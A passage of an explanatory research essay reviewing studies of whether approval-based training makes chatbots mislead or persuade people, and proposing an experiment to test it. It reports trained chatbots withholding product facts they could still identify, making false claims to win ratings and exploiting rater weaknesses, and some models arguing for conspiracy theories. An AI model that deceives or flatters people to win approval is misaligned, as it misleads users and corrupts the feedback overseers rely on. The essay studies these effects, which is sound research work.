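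When the researchers asked the model directly, its answers suggested that it could still identify which products had the feature but had mainly become less inclined to report that information.

The ratings behind the 48% figure came from an AI model rather than people. The trained models came from an earlier article by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger Llama model played the customers. It read conversations from two imaginary stores and chose the more satisfying service, and the researchers used 10,000 of these choices for training. In the *Machine Bullshit* study, people only labeled misleading language or checked the AI judge's labels. Nobody measured what a person believed about a product before and after talking to the chatbot.

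The results also don't show that the chatbot became more convincing, because it could mislead more customers just by making false claims more often. Suppose customers believe 80% of its false claims both before and after training. When the cheapest product lacks the feature, the share of customers it misleads would still rise from about 9% to 54%.

### Two hundred real shoppers

The earlier article did include a test with 200 people. The researchers assigned each person a feature that the product had to have. The person then questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

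Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. The other half used one trained on "hindsight" ratings, which simulated customers gave after learning how their purchase had turned out. In the table, value is −1 for a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
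|---|---|---|
| People's first rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the truth | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

This is the strongest evidence from real people in these three studies. Participants at first rated both chatbots about equally, even though one led them to much worse decisions. Liang and colleagues found no detectable correlation between a person's first rating of that chatbot and the value of their decision, whereas people who rated the other chatbot higher tended to have made better decisions. Collecting ratings only after customers know the outcome therefore looks like a promising safeguard, at least when the outcome soon becomes obvious.

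The test had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it can't show that training on immediate ratings raised real people's approval. Real customers may also be harder to please than simulated ones. More than 80% of the simulated ratings in *Machine Bullshit* were 5, so their average must be at least 4.2, while real shoppers gave a similarly trained chatbot an average of 3.74. But the two tests may not have used exactly the same version of the chatbot.

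The researchers also didn't ask people directly what they believed. Buying a television suggests that someone accepted the chatbot's claim about it, but a customer who was unsure about the claim might also buy it.

### From simulated raters to real ones

Simulations like these are good evidence for premise 3 of the argument for exploited approval, that training rewards responses which win more approval than they deserve. If raters have a weakness and the model sometimes happens to exploit it, training can quickly make that behaviour common. But premise 2, that real raters make such mistakes, needs evidence from people.

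Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with real users. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of users would give this kind of feedback. That is reasonable, but the 2% experiment assumes that these users reliably reward encouragement of serious harm and that the model can learn to identify them. The sycophancy experiments and the withdrawn GPT-4o update make a milder version of this plausible, though someone who likes hearing that they were right in a quarrel might still be alarmed by a chatbot that recommends heroin.

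Researchers can test how closely simulated raters match people on a particular task. For the marketplace, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of stores, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer on all ten. This is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of 85% would still produce ten matches out of ten about 20% of the time. A majority vote also hides any small group of unusual raters, the group that matters most in the 2% experiment.

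The ten pairs came from the training scenarios, and agreement on those may not last as training changes the model's replies. A model might learn to please simulated users in ways that don't please real ones, and the simulation would then exaggerate the danger. The simulation could also miss a danger, because real users may have weaknesses that simulated users lack. A model that behaved well in simulated training could still learn to exploit those weaknesses once a developer trained it on real users' clicks.

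## An experiment that would decide the question

None of the studies so far has trained one copy of a model on approval and another on belief change, then measured both outcomes in people. An experiment that did this, using questions with known answers, could show whether training on approval makes a model more persuasive and whether its accuracy rises with its persuasiveness. Researchers have already tested most parts of this design separately.

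### One model, three rewards

The researchers would first collect conversations between people and a single starting model. Each conversation would be about a question with a definite answer that the person doesn't know, such as whether a long lease allows subletting. The researchers would record how the person rated the reply, how far the person's belief moved towards the model's answer, and whether that answer was correct.

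They then train one version of the model for each outcome. For approval and belief change, they first train a reward model on the recorded conversations. For correctness, they can check each new answer directly, which gives that version a more reliable reward than the other two. All three versions start from the same model and are trained on the same questions.

Two mistakes could spoil the comparison. The first is giving the model or the reward models only part of the lease, which would repeat the missing-text problem in Wen and colleagues' reading task. The second is rewarding raw movement in belief. Someone who is 90% sure that the lease allows subletting can become only ten points more sure but ninety points less sure, so the model would learn to contradict people. Rewarding the share of the available distance that a person moved would reduce this problem.

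The experiment needs to train each version at several strengths, for example with a weak, medium and strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, because approval and correctness might rise together at first and diverge only under heavy training. A gap that widens steadily as training gets stronger would also be more convincing than a gap measured at one strength.

A model can be trained to change its audience's beliefs, at least when the audience is another model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small Llama model that became more persuasive through reinforcement learning. The gains carried over to two models that were not used in its training.

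Training all the versions on simulated people would be cheaper, but a model trained on the wrong simulated audience might learn to repeat itself. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a script that just repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The script came first or second out of six when ordinary language models played the audience, but last when the audience was a simulator that kept track of related beliefs.

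### What to ask, and in what order

Before the conversation, participants estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the lease allows subletting. Afterwards they answer that question again, rate the reply, and estimate how likely it is that the clause it quotes exists. The last question measures belief about the response separately, because someone could accept the answer while suspecting that the model invented the quotation.

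In the conspiracy experiments and in Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study, participants always reported their beliefs before they rated the AI. Someone who has just reported a large change of mind may give a higher rating to be consistent. The new experiment should ask these questions in random order and rely mainly on each person's first answer, which the other questions can't have affected.

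The researchers then reveal the correct answer and ask for another rating. Suppose a wrong reply from the approval-trained version gets 5.5 out of 7 at first, and one from the starting model gets 4.5. If both fall to 3 after the reveal, the extra point probably depended on people thinking the reply was right. If they fall to 4 and 3, it probably came from something else, such as a pleasant tone. To keep people from repeating their first rating, some participants should give a rating only after the reveal. Participants who rate replies to several questions should get all the correct answers at the end, because learning that one reply was wrong could make them suspicious of the next.

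Everyone would learn the answer, not just those who bought something, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping test.

People discover mistakes less neatly in daily life than in an experiment. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again when later browsing or email suggests the person has acted on the subject. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 follow-up ratings. When their trust in a reply changed, it usually fell, often after they had checked other sources. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but researchers could use the tool to test whether a reveal in an experiment resembles what happens to ordinary users.

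Moore and colleagues' software, PersuasionTrace, could show when beliefs change during a conversation, because it asks people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from the model. In one analysis, 44 people hardly changed their beliefs, while 40 shifted by about 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then moved part of the way back. Also asking for an approval rating after each message would show whether approval tends to rise before or after belief does.

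Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change how people respond, so a randomly chosen group should answer only at the beginning and end. The claims in their study were mostly matters of opinion, but the software and data are public, so other researchers could add questions with known answers.

### What each side predicts

Each cell in this table compares a trained version with the starting model.

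| Version trained for | Approval | Belief change | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Did the training work? | Does winning approval also teach persuasion? | Does quality keep up? |
| Belief change | Do people like more persuasive replies? | Did the training work? | Does persuasion training reduce accuracy? |
| Correctness | Do people prefer correct replies? | Are correct replies more convincing? | Did the training work? |

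We can learn little from a version's other results if it hasn't improved on the outcome it was trained for. A version trained for belief change could easily fail to improve on it, since the preference stage in Dalmiere and colleagues' study had no detectable effect.

The two sides make different predictions about the other cells.

| Result | If persuasion scores are a good warning | If the critics are right |
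|---|---|---|
| Belief change, after training for approval | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Approval, after training for belief change | Rises | Hardly changes, or falls |
| Correct answers, after training for approval | Rise less than approval does, or fall | Could go either way |
| Approval-trained version's lead in ratings among people who already know the answer | Mostly disappears | Mostly remains |

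The critics could predict that correctness would fall or that it wouldn't, because they doubt the evidence from persuasion experiments, not necessarily the danger. If approval rose, correctness fell and belief change stayed the same, approval-based training would be exploiting approval in a way that persuasion experiments miss. The warning would be right, but those experiments would have been poor evidence for it.

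It would count even more against using persuasion experiments as evidence if the approval-trained version gave more correct answers at every training strength and people accepted fewer of its wrong ones. It would count strongly against the critics if training for either approval or belief change increased both, especially if the effects grew with more training and people also accepted more wrong answers.

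A correct reply may be more persuasive for good reasons, so the researchers should look at wrong answers separately. But the versions will get different questions wrong, and people are easier to mislead on some questions than on others. The researchers could therefore tell every version which answer to defend in half of the test conversations. They could use that half to measure how well each version can mislead people, and the other half to measure how often it does so when it chooses its own answer.

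### When a correlation is misleading

Suppose the approval-trained version raises both ratings and belief change, and the people who changed their minds most also gave the highest ratings. A natural explanation would be that the model won approval by persuading people. Psychologists often test such explanations with mediation analysis, which checks whether a treatment's effect shrinks after accounting for a possible intermediate cause, called the mediator. Here the treatment is the training and the mediator is belief change.

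*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains how this method can find a mechanism that doesn't exist, even in a randomized experiment. In Simonsohn's example, some calculus students get weekly quizzes, and researchers want to know whether the quizzes improve grades by making students study more. Students who love mathematics also study more, and they do other things that improve their grades. The analysis will attribute some of the effect of those other things to studying.

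Trust in AI could cause the same problem here. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report that people who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, another version of their article on the conspiracy experiments). These people may also rate AI higher whether or not it persuades them. The numbers below are invented.

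| Person | Version | Belief change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | Starting model | 0 points | 4 |
| Trusting | Starting model | 10 points | 5 |
| Wary | Trained for approval | 10 points | 5 |
| Trusting | Trained for approval | 20 points | 6 |

Belief change has no effect on ratings in this example. Everyone gives the trained version an extra point for its friendlier tone, and trusting people give either version an extra point. But a mediation analysis compares people whose beliefs changed equally. The two people who moved ten points both gave a 5, so training seems to make no difference beyond its effect on beliefs, and the analysis would attribute the whole increase to belief change.

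Influence could also run the other way, if people are readier to believe a reply they enjoy.

### People who already know the answer

A better test controls what people believe. Before showing the reply, the researchers tell a randomly chosen group of participants whether the lease allows subletting and show them the clause that proves it. The reply can then barely change what these participants believe about the lease, so it can't win their approval that way.

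Suppose people who don't know the answer rate the approval-trained version 0.8 points higher than the starting model, and people who do know rate it 0.3 points higher. The 0.3 must come from something other than belief about the lease. The remaining 0.5 depends on people not knowing the answer, but it isn't a pure measure of persuasion, because people who know the answer may also be less charmed by a friendly tone.

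Informed people might give every wrong reply the lowest possible rating, which would hide any difference between versions, so the test should include correct replies too. Telling people the answer also removes only false beliefs about the answer, not false beliefs about the response. For example, they may know what the lease allows and still believe a false claim that the model checked local housing law. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments can't remove every threat to conclusions about mediators.

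*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes a design with three randomly assigned groups that would suit this experiment. In the first group, researchers control both the treatment and the mediator, then measure the outcome. In the other two, they vary only the treatment, measuring the mediator in the second group and the outcome in the third. Here, the first group would learn the answer before rating the reply, the second would only report their beliefs after reading it, and the third would only rate it. Participants who answer the belief question first already provide the second group, and those who rate first provide the third.

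Other methods rely on weaker assumptions or on changing the replies. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) develops tests of whether a treatment works *only* through one mediator. Suppose both versions defend the same answers, and training makes people more likely to accept an answer, never less. If training raised approval only by getting people to accept answers, the share who reject the answer but still rate the reply highly couldn't grow. A rise in that share from 10% to 15%, if too large to be chance, would show that training raised approval in some other way too.

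*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes adding or removing features of the treatment that should affect some mediators but not others. The researchers could delete friendly openings from a random half of the replies. If the lead in ratings shrank but belief change stayed the same, tone would explain part of that lead.

### How many people it would take

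Suppose the researchers want to detect a two-point difference in average final belief, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues gained by choosing replies with their reward model. Assume that individual beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is:

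n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference from two points to one would quadruple the required sample size.

Three versions at three strengths, plus the starting model, make ten groups, or 24,500 people. The mediation design needs three full-size groups in place of each of these, which brings the total to 73,500. Paying each person $20 an hour for ten minutes would cost about $245,000, not counting the conversations used for training. The 2025 political study was about as large, counting people again each time they took part.

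If starting and final beliefs have a correlation of 0.8, accounting for starting beliefs would reduce the number of people needed for the belief question to about 880 per group. Testing whether the lead in ratings differs between informed and uninformed people takes more, because it compares two differences. To detect a two-point gap between the leads, on a 0-to-100 rating scale with the same spread, the researchers would need about 4,900 people in each of four groups.

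The critics partly predict no effect, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there isn't one. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how small an effect counts as negligible. Suppose they choose anything under two points in either direction. If the true effect is zero, they would need about 2,700 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it falls within those limits.

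Dalmiere and colleagues planned to detect an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, about eight points here, and calculated that they needed about 146 people per group. A study of that size would detect a two-point effect only about one time in ten.

The experiment would also need many questions, because persuasion can vary widely from one to another. In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, opinions moved much more on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico than on whether social networks make people stupid. With only ten questions about leases, even a large sample could give a precise result that applied to few questions beyond those ten.

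### Cheaper tests

The quickest test would be to correlate ratings with belief change in the existing data from the conspiracy experiments, comparing people who began with similar trust in AI. This wouldn't establish causation, but a correlation near zero would make it less likely that persuasion was the main source of approval.

Another test would measure replies without training a model. The starting model would write 12 candidate replies to each of 100 messages. One group of people would rate the replies, another would report their beliefs, and the researchers would check whether each reply is correct. The results would give estimates of *r*, the correlation between approval and belief change, and *q*, the correlation between approval and quality.

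The main difficulty is noise. Suppose the replies' true persuasive effects have a standard deviation of two points, and 20 people report their beliefs after reading each one. Differences between those people would obscure most of the differences between replies. A true correlation of 0.3 between ratings and persuasive effects would appear as about 0.10, even if the ratings were measured perfectly. With 1,200 replies, the researchers could still distinguish that from zero, but they would have to correct for the noise to estimate the correlation's real size. The test would require 24,000 belief reports, though each person could provide several. Its results would apply only to the starting model.

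Ranking many models on both approval and persuasion would be simpler but less informative. With 19 models, as in the 2025 political study, an observed correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.72.

Persuasion scores can reflect a model's willingness to follow instructions as well as its skill. When Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in only 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. A low persuasion score therefore wouldn't show that GPT-5.2 was bad at persuasion.

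A fairer comparison would use two versions of an open model, one from just before approval-based training and one from just after, where a developer has published both. The researchers could test them on the same questions without training anything themselves. However, this would measure the effect of the developer's whole training stage, which may have rewarded things besides approval.

### Ethical limits

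Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, which rules out training a model on whether people follow dangerous medical advice. Questions about an invented lease are much safer. Telling participants the right answer also corrects any false belief about it, though researchers should point out other false claims in the reply too. Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood.

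Participants should also know beforehand that the AI may be wrong, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. The warning could make them more careful than ordinary users, and the experiment would then underestimate how often a model misleads people in daily life.

The version trained to change beliefs is a risk because it may become good at convincing people of false answers. Moore and colleagues point out that better measurements of persuasion could also help someone build a more manipulative system. The researchers could publish their questions and results but keep that model private, and they could leave politics and medicine out of its training. But a result about leases may not hold for medical advice, where people have more to lose and may check more carefully.
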